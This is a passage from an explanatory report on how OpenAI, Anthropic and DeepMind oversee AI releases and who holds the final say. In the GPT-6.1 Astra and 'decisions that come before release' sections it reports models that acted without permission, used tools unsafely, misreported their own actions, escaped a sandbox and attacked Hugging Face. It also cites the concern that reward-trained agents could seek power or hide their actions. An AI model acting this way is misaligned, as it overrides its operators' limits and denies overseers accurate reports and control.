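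DeepMind had meanwhile gained a little more control over the panel. The reviewers agreed to give it at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside their annual report, which gave the company time to prepare a reply but no right to block publication. A DeepMind executive had the final say over new appointments. The reviewers, who had been unpaid, proposed that DeepMind pay them a fee of £6,157 a year. They had earlier considered asking a foundation to pay them, which would have made them more independent, but thought people might ask why an outside funder should save DeepMind money.

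On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind (2018) announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quotes the explanation that the panel had been set up to govern a UK entity, which would now become part of a global one.

The panel had asked for a stronger separation from Alphabet, and the company did roughly the opposite. The move did not necessarily break any promise about patient data. DeepMind said that information governance remained a top priority, but the reviewers would no longer be there to check. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that members had also questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician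 support app Streams* reported that Google later shut down Streams too. There is no sign that this was related to the loss of the panel.

### What gave the advisers leverage

Advice is easiest to follow before a company has committed itself. Altman had publicly promised adult mode about three months before OpenAI briefed the council on its progress, so cancelling the feature would have disappointed customers and embarrassed him. DeepMind received the patient records before its panel existed. Early notice helps advisers only if the company tells them what it intends to do. Axon told its board about a drone early on but then announced a different use for it.

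The right to publish gave DeepMind's reviewers influence without requiring them to resign or wait for a scandal. DeepMind knew they would report every year and journalists would probably read the result. The reviewers got results mainly on matters that were fairly easy to fix, such as publishing contracts. Separating DeepMind permanently from Alphabet would have required Alphabet to give up control over part of its business, and a critical report was not enough to make it do that.

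Resignation can put more pressure on a company, but an adviser can only do it once. Axon could have dismissed a single departure as a personal quarrel, but nine were much harder to dismiss. The members had valued being able to see what police suppliers were thinking of building and to warn legislators and the public about it, and they gave that up by leaving. A credible threat to resign might be more valuable than resigning, because the advisers keep their seats if the company backs down.

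Advisers who leave quietly put little pressure on a company. Two members are missing from OpenAI's page about the Expert Council, and a reader couldn't tell from the page whether they left in protest at adult mode.

Press attention can give advisers influence that their formal role does not. The Expert Council had no announced right to publish, but the Wall Street Journal made the council's objections public. Journalists are more likely to cover disputes about sex, children or armed drones than a warning that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili, which might matter just as much. A company that expects its advisers to leak to reporters may also tell them less.

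### Quiet successes and quiet failures

These cases may make advisers look weaker than they are. If an adviser persuades a company early on to drop a dangerous feature, the feature never launches, nobody resigns, and the press probably doesn't report it. Axon's withdrawal of its social media tool attracted far less attention than the drone did. OpenAI's consultation with experts on parental controls may be another quiet success.

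But failures can also go unnoticed by the public. If nobody had told the Journal about the January meeting, people would have known the Expert Council mainly from OpenAI's posts, which describe helpful advice but mention no disputes.

It is therefore impossible to estimate from famous disputes how often companies follow advice. They do disprove the claim that a company would never continue with a product after its own advisers unanimously objected, because OpenAI did so between January and March 2026.

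A better test would track every recommendation a group made, including the routine ones. DeepMind's reviewers came close to this in their second report, which revisited their concerns from a year earlier and included the company's responses. They were satisfied that DeepMind had dealt with the security weaknesses, and noted that it had published its new contracts. They were less satisfied with its work with patients. They thought the user group was not diverse enough, and that reimbursing its members with shop vouchers instead of cash was hardest on the poorest. They would presumably have followed up on their recommendations about Alphabet in the same way, but the panel closed before its third report was due.

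## Who decides whether a model is released?

OpenAI's wellbeing advisers objected to adult mode but had no vote on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a new model. A group of senior staff advises him, a committee of directors can review his decision, and the full board can reverse it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's main safety framework, sets out this procedure and the company's published rules for testing models against risk thresholds. The procedure doesn't require anyone to consult outsiders before a release.

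### Which dangers count

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or irreversible.

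Erotic chats would almost certainly fail these tests, because emotional dependence develops gradually and OpenAI could withdraw the feature. So the dispute over adult mode seems to have fallen outside the procedure. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in this version of the framework and relies on its usage policies to prevent political manipulation.

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. It also applies to some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, even if only OpenAI's employees use them.

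### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from several parts of the company.

The advisory group decides whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A model with a High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model with a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical.

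OpenAI chooses in advance which test scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but the scores do not bind the advisory group. The group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence and can ask for more, including tests by outside specialists. This discretion is sensible because a test can be badly designed. But it also makes the rule hard to enforce, since an outsider can't point to a score to prove that OpenAI broke the rule.

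If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

At OpenAI, Altman or his designee makes the final decision on whether to release a model and can accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who keeps recommending delays may not be reappointed. The leadership also decides how much to spend on safeguards.

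The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review these decisions and require reports from the leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

Suppose the model that helps with break-ins only in Swahili has a High cyber rating. If staff test it in Swahili, the fault should appear in the Safeguards Report, and the advisory group could recommend fixing it before release. Altman could disagree and decide the remaining risk is small enough. The SSC could ask him to explain, and the board could overrule him. But if staff test the model only in English, everyone in this chain may approve it without knowing about the fault.

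An employee who noticed the fault could report it through OpenAI's internal procedure for raising concerns. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. The public has no right to request these, but OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, redacted where necessary to protect intellectual property or safety. It doesn't promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that Altman had rejected it.

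Competition can also change the standard. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI announced the change, but not whether it judged the risk correctly.

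### What outsiders may contribute

OpenAI decides when a release warrants hiring outside organisations to test a model's abilities or try to defeat its safeguards. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for their opinions on the evidence, and it weighs their opinions with everything else.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

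Outsiders gained little from the change. OpenAI wrote that it "may solicit" input from experts and "other stakeholders", so it could consult hospital managers about cyberattacks, for example, but does not have to. It refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it makes release decisions. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for the purposes of EU law, but this second board is also part of OpenAI.

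OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators' findings could influence a release, but access alone does not give them a vote in the decision.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, less than ten days after it dissolved its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) names Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, as members of the new committee. Carrier Management (2024) also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head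 of security, Matt Knight.

The committee could hardly check management because its members included the chief executive and two of his senior staff. Its first job was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and then make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI also planned to consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency.

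The review led to a new committee without Altman. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee" with four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.
- Adam D'Angelo co-founded and runs the question-and-answer website Quora.
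- Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general.
- Nicole Seligman is a former general counsel of Sony.

OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and OpenAI also promised the directors regular contact with its safety and security teams. A director who can question the engineers is more likely to notice gaps in testing, such as a model not having been tested in Swahili.

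After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remained a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. The deal required the SSC's chair to be off the commercial company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology. He also became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

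Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but described these figures as subjective beliefs. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

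Christiano feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve themselves faster than people could make them safe. Developers train AI agents by rewarding success, which he thought could lead the agents to seek power or hide their actions to earn more reward. He argued that developers could reduce the danger on their own by strengthening safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down when necessary, but he believed governments would also need to coordinate.

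He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He was encouraged that the other SSC members took the risks seriously. He also wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC does badly by that standard because it works in private and outsiders can verify very little of what it does.

### Can the SSC delay a release, or does it have the final say?

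OpenAI's own documents support a more limited role for the SSC than the final say over releases that some press reports gave it in 2026. In 2024, the company wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", and that this included authority "to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the SSC more vaguely as overseeing major model releases. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, published two months later, the leadership makes all final decisions, the SSC can review them, and only the board can reverse them.

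The restructuring may have strengthened the committee. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett understood the deal with California to include a right to control safety procedures and halt the release of models, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A right to halt a release is stronger than a right to review it and gives the committee close to a veto, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI needs the committee's approval for each release.

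The difference matters when the committee does nothing. If OpenAI needed its approval, a model would stay unreleased until the directors had examined it. Under the published procedure, Altman's decision stands unless somebody intervenes, so a busy or badly informed committee can let a dangerous model through. It's also unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed, because the 2024 wording could mean either that it can act alone or that it needs the board's support.

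OpenAI's more recent language is no stronger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) stated that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. The SSC's role in writing the rules may also have shrunk. In 2024, OpenAI planned a unified safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under the 2026 governance framework, OpenAI presents major changes to the SSC "for oversight", which suggests that the directors can object to the changes but don't have to approve them.

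There doesn't seem to be a documented case of the SSC stopping or delaying a release. The committee may have done so privately, staff may have fixed problems before it had to act, or it may never have used the power.

### Thresholds at other developers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had also adopted capability thresholds by August 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and first proposed this kind of policy, found that nine developers had such thresholds and twelve had policies with safeguards for models in use.

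xAI relied more than most on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can check a numerical rule more easily than OpenAI's holistic judgment, provided the company publishes both the score and the limit. But somebody at the company still has to choose the benchmark, and could replace a test that a new model was about to fail.

A threshold doesn't determine who at a company decides whether a model has crossed it, or who may release the model anyway. Companies often revise the policies that set these thresholds. For example, METR's comparison predates version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so it doesn't show who approves a release at Anthropic now.

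### GPT-6 Astra

August 2026 brought the first real test of OpenAI's rules for Critical models. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, from several days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on its cyber features.

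This appears to conflict with the framework. For a Critical cyber capability, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August it was still preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and in September it judged Astra under the existing one.

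OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Its promise to specify safeguards didn't require it to publish them in a particular document, and its September announcement described the safeguards it now required for Critical capabilities. It had also paused its largest planned training run in August while it strengthened its protections. But the pause doesn't show whether all further development of Astra stopped. OpenAI was also deciding what counted as adequate protection while preparing to sell the model that needed it, and even a conscientious company would find it hard to ignore the release date.

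OpenAI announced its judgments about Astra in the company's name. Under the framework, Altman or his designee would have approved the release after hearing from the advisory group. No public record has turned up of what the group recommended, whether anyone dissented, or whether the SSC examined the decision. OpenAI may have followed every step, but outsiders can't verify that.

Some outside evidence reached the public only after the release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported this in late September. OpenAI may have known about the results earlier, but customers and journalists could not use them to argue for a delay.

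A Critical rating does not prevent a model's release. In November, OpenAI released another model with that rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Selling such a tool only to trusted security specialists could make software safer, but the people who use that software have to rely on OpenAI to choose the specialists well.

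### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

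Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission or used external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult work, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. The persistence that helps an agent fix a software bug is dangerous when the obstacle is a security control.

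Jain is on record as explaining the decision, but not as making it. Altman may have designated Jain to decide, or Jain may have been speaking for others. CBS News does not mention the SSC. Christiano had joined that committee less than three weeks earlier, but nothing connects him to the decision.

Jain didn't say in the published remarks how often the model exceeded its authority or what rate would have been acceptable. OpenAI has promised to publish test results for major deployments, but it has no clear duty to publish them for a model it doesn't release. Outsiders may therefore learn less about a model that fails OpenAI's tests than about one that passes.

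The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release over a safety problem. It is weaker evidence that the company's oversight system works, because OpenAI had other good reasons to wait. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results. OpenAI was also under heavy political pressure after several of its agents escaped their limits, and its executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A stricter test of the SSC would be a model that customers wanted and management considered safe, but the committee did not.

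### Decisions that come before release

In July 2026, before any decision about their release, experimental OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California later sued OpenAI, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". Whether or not the allegations are true, a committee that intervened only at release would have been too late to prevent the attack.

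OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and another before it could go to customers.

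These reviews give the advisory group and the SSC more chances to stop a dangerous model, but OpenAI's wording does not guarantee that either will take part in every review. The table compares the written release procedure with what is publicly known about the two Astra decisions.

| Step | OpenAI's written rule | GPT-6 Astra, released | GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Staff test; outside tests are optional | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Internal safety tests |
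| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | No public record found | No public record found |
| Decide | Chief executive or designee | Announced in the company's name | Explained by Saachi Jain; decision-maker not named |
| Overrule | The SSC can review and seek a delay; the board can reverse | No intervention found | No intervention found |
| Consult outsiders | Optional | Experts contributed; no sign that they had a vote | No outside role found |

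## Who appoints and removes the people with the final say?

OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive's decision to release a model, so it matters who chooses the directors. A nonprofit foundation appoints them. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. The founders of Meta and xAI control their companies themselves.

### Anthropic's shares and directors

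Anthropic is now a listed company. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. The buyers got very little say in how Anthropic is run. In its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company divided its stock into five classes:

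| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
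| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Classes F and T have one share each. With its Class T share, the Trust elects four of the seven directors. The Class F and Class A holders elect the other three, but since Class F always outvotes Class A, the founders in effect choose all three. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that these would be Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair; and a third person not yet named.

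The founders' company, Founder LLC, gives each member one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If there is no majority among the founders, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split evenly over a shareholder proposal, and 70 per cent of the Class A votes support it. The Class F votes then also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes.

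Founders can keep this power without holding much Anthropic stock. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculated that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say. The Class F share has no expiry date and disappears only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the company quickly.

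Anthropic added the founders' share late. The first of seven drafts of its prospectus gave control to the Trust alone, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). After the change, the Trust kept its majority of board seats, but the founders gained a lasting majority in nearly every other vote.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Both appear to hold seats that the Trust fills, so the trustees could change the committee by replacing them. Neither is an AI researcher. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the committee has no publicly known power to delay a release.

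Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express.

According to an unconfirmed press account, the seventh director also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Anthropic mentions no such condition on the cover of the prospectus, although it writes that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. The condition would matter a great deal if it applied to one of the Trust's four seats, because the trustees could then fill only three of the seven board seats on their own. It would matter little for the third stockholder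 seat, which the founders control anyway.

### Who could replace Dario Amodei?

The Trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit pointed out. That is the board's job. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would have to proceed roughly as follows:

1. The trustees ask the four directors they elect to replace him.
2. If any of the four refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others.
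3. The four vote to dismiss him, which gives them a majority of the seven-member board.
4. The board appoints a successor.

This plan can fail if a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a writer on the forum LessWrong, reported in October that one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. It also reported that under the charter then in force, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He presumably would have one in a vote on his own job, but a motion to remove him would still fail if the directors split three to three, unless he also had to abstain from the original vote. The trustees could avoid the problem by filling the seat first.

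If the board dismissed Amodei, he would still be a director until the Class F and Class A holders replaced him. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Amodei might well keep his vote in Founder LLC too if the board dismissed him over a disagreement about safety, without any misconduct.

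The founders can't dismiss him on their own through an ordinary board vote, because they choose only three directors. Even if six of them united against him, they would still need one of the Trust's directors to agree. The public shareholders can't dismiss him at all.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the trustees won a board vote to remove Amodei but most of the staff wanted him back, the trustees might then lose their authority.

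### How the Trust chooses its members

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees had no financial interest in the company and had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

Only one of the first five is still there. Lichtenberg listed the four trustees in office in late October 2026, with the fifth seat empty:

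- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair and the only remaining founding trustee, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

Bernanke's appointment makes sense for a company that expects AI to disrupt the economy. He led a central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, so he has experience making unpopular decisions under pressure from powerful businesses, though much less experience judging whether an AI model will deceive its users.

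The first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but none of the current four has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trustees can compensate by asking researchers for advice or electing a director who understands the subject, but only if someone notices the problem first.

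Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, moved from the Trust to Anthropic. Nothing suggests he went easy on the company as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes to work at Anthropic later has something to gain from its success. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that incentive.

Nobody outside this small group helps choose the trustees. The trustees must use their powers to balance stockholders' interests with the interests of people affected by Anthropic's conduct, but those people can't nominate a trustee or vote one out.

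### The case for the Trust

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic gave this accountability to stockholders as its main reason for creating the Trust. A public benefit corporation's directors must weigh the public interest, but the legal form alone doesn't make them answer to anyone who represents it. A director who wants to keep a board seat that the Trust fills has some reason to care what the trustees think about safety, and so does a chief executive whom those directors can dismiss.

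The Trust can therefore be effective without removing anyone. Suppose Anthropic's staff discover the fault that lets a model help with break-ins in Swahili, and the executives want to release the model anyway. The Trust's directors could insist on a delay, knowing that the trustees would support them. In a company whose investors elect the board, the same directors might worry about losing their seats if they insisted.

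The Trust is also hard for outside investors to capture. They can't buy the Class T share on the market, and a takeover of the Class A stock would not give them the Trust's four seats. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes.

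The Class F share may even protect the Trust from investors, as long as the founders believe in the Trust. Before the listing, investors could hope to form a majority large enough to change the structure. The founders now hold 50.1 per cent of general votes, so investors can't win any decision that counts those votes without the founders' support.

Anthropic must notify the Trust of certain major actions. The examples loops mentioned are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene before the deal closed. Ordinary releases are not among these examples, so the trustees may learn about the Swahili fault only if a director tells them.

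### The case against it

The Trust's critics complain about secrecy. In October, loops noted that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement, which governs the Trust, nor a separate voting agreement to which the Trust seems to be a party. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the voting agreement was harmless or obliged the trustees to elect certain people. Anthropic had little reason to withhold such terms, since they don't reveal how to build a model or break into one.

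The amendment rules are a more serious weakness. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It defended these "failsafe" provisions by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need repairs. It set the required majorities to rise as the Trust gained power over the board.

That is a fair argument for having some way to amend the Trust, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise become incompetent or extreme, and nobody could remove them. But an override is most dangerous to the Trust in a dispute with the founders, which is also when the public would most need an independent check. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the founders could take part in overruling the body that was checking one of them. They would have to persuade Anthropic's employees, who may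 care more about safety than most companies' employees do. But the employees also own stock, which can lose value when a product is delayed.

The Trust has also been slow to use its powers. It filled the last of its four board seats in April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. Jay Kreps, another of the four directors, resigned in May, and the trustees hadn't replaced him by early October. The Trust's directors therefore formed a majority of the board for less than two months before the company began preparing its listing documents for the public. loops urged the trustees to fill the seat.

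A careful search for a good director can take several months, and Anthropic's first search for trustees took a year. The trustees had also met the original four-year deadline for electing a majority of the board. But a missing director mattered more than usual during those months, because Anthropic was making some of its most important decisions about its own control, including the creation of the founders' share.

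The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed management. As with OpenAI's safety committee, this could mean that it influences decisions privately or not at all. The Trust also has no authority over Anthropic's day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so it can't directly order a delay.

The Trust seems to be a real check on investors but a doubtful one on the founders. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Investors should take that warning seriously, but for everyone else it matters more what happens when the Trust and the founders disagree. Publishing both agreements would at least let outsiders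 work out which side would formally prevail.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a commercial subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, in 2019 to raise money from investors. When OpenAI wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, it needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity gives away its assets improperly.

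OpenAI reached agreements with both in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, compared with Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent. The foundation kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, so its power doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation must have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and it must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

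On safety, OpenAI's rule for directors is stricter than the one in Anthropic's prospectus, which requires directors to balance the public interest against stockholders' returns. OpenAI's rule is still hard to enforce, because a director who approves a risky release for the money can say that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission, and may believe it.

The overlap between the two boards is a greater problem. At the time of the agreements, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors allowed an unsafe release, the Foundation could replace them, but nearly all the people deciding whether to do so would be judging their own decision. The requirement for two separate directors helps with information and dissent, but two people can't outvote the rest.

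The Foundation also owns shares that could pay for a great deal of charitable work if the company does well, so its directors have a legitimate reason to want higher revenue. Anthropic's trustees don't face that conflict, because the Class T share carries no claim on profits.

The two elected state attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's arrangement from outside the company. California has since shown that it is willing to sue OpenAI, although its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face raises different legal claims. An attorney general can't judge every model before its release, but could act if the Foundation gave up control of the company. No public official has agreed to a comparable role in Anthropic's Trust.

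### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Four of its six members voted to remove him: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no details. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chair of the board and resigned the same day.

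OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company but had no board seat or vote, and the staff had no vote either. Within three days of the firing, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who was himself a director, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned.

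The directors could keep their authority, but they risked having almost nothing left to govern. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

Many employees liked Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly, and they had heard no convincing reason for his dismissal. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Nobody can reliably separate these motives, because signing the letter served all of them.

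The episode is weaker evidence about safety disputes than people sometimes assume. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the directors, who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. That would have made it hard for them to oversee safety even if no particular release was in dispute.

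The outcome might have been different if the directors had gathered written evidence, chosen a permanent successor and explained themselves to senior staff immediately. They did gain something, since Altman agreed to an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024. But his dismissal lasted less than five days, which shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker when the staff can leave together for a rich competitor.

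Anthropic's trustees could face a revolt like the one at OpenAI, where the employees won without a formal vote. If the trustees' directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a dangerous model, the other founders and most of the staff might demand his return. Besides threatening to leave, the employees would apparently have a formal way to help the founders overrule the Trust.

Investors without votes could apply pressure too. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and would still have to pay for these if its board slowed the company down. The directors would also see investors' reaction in the share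 price within minutes, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

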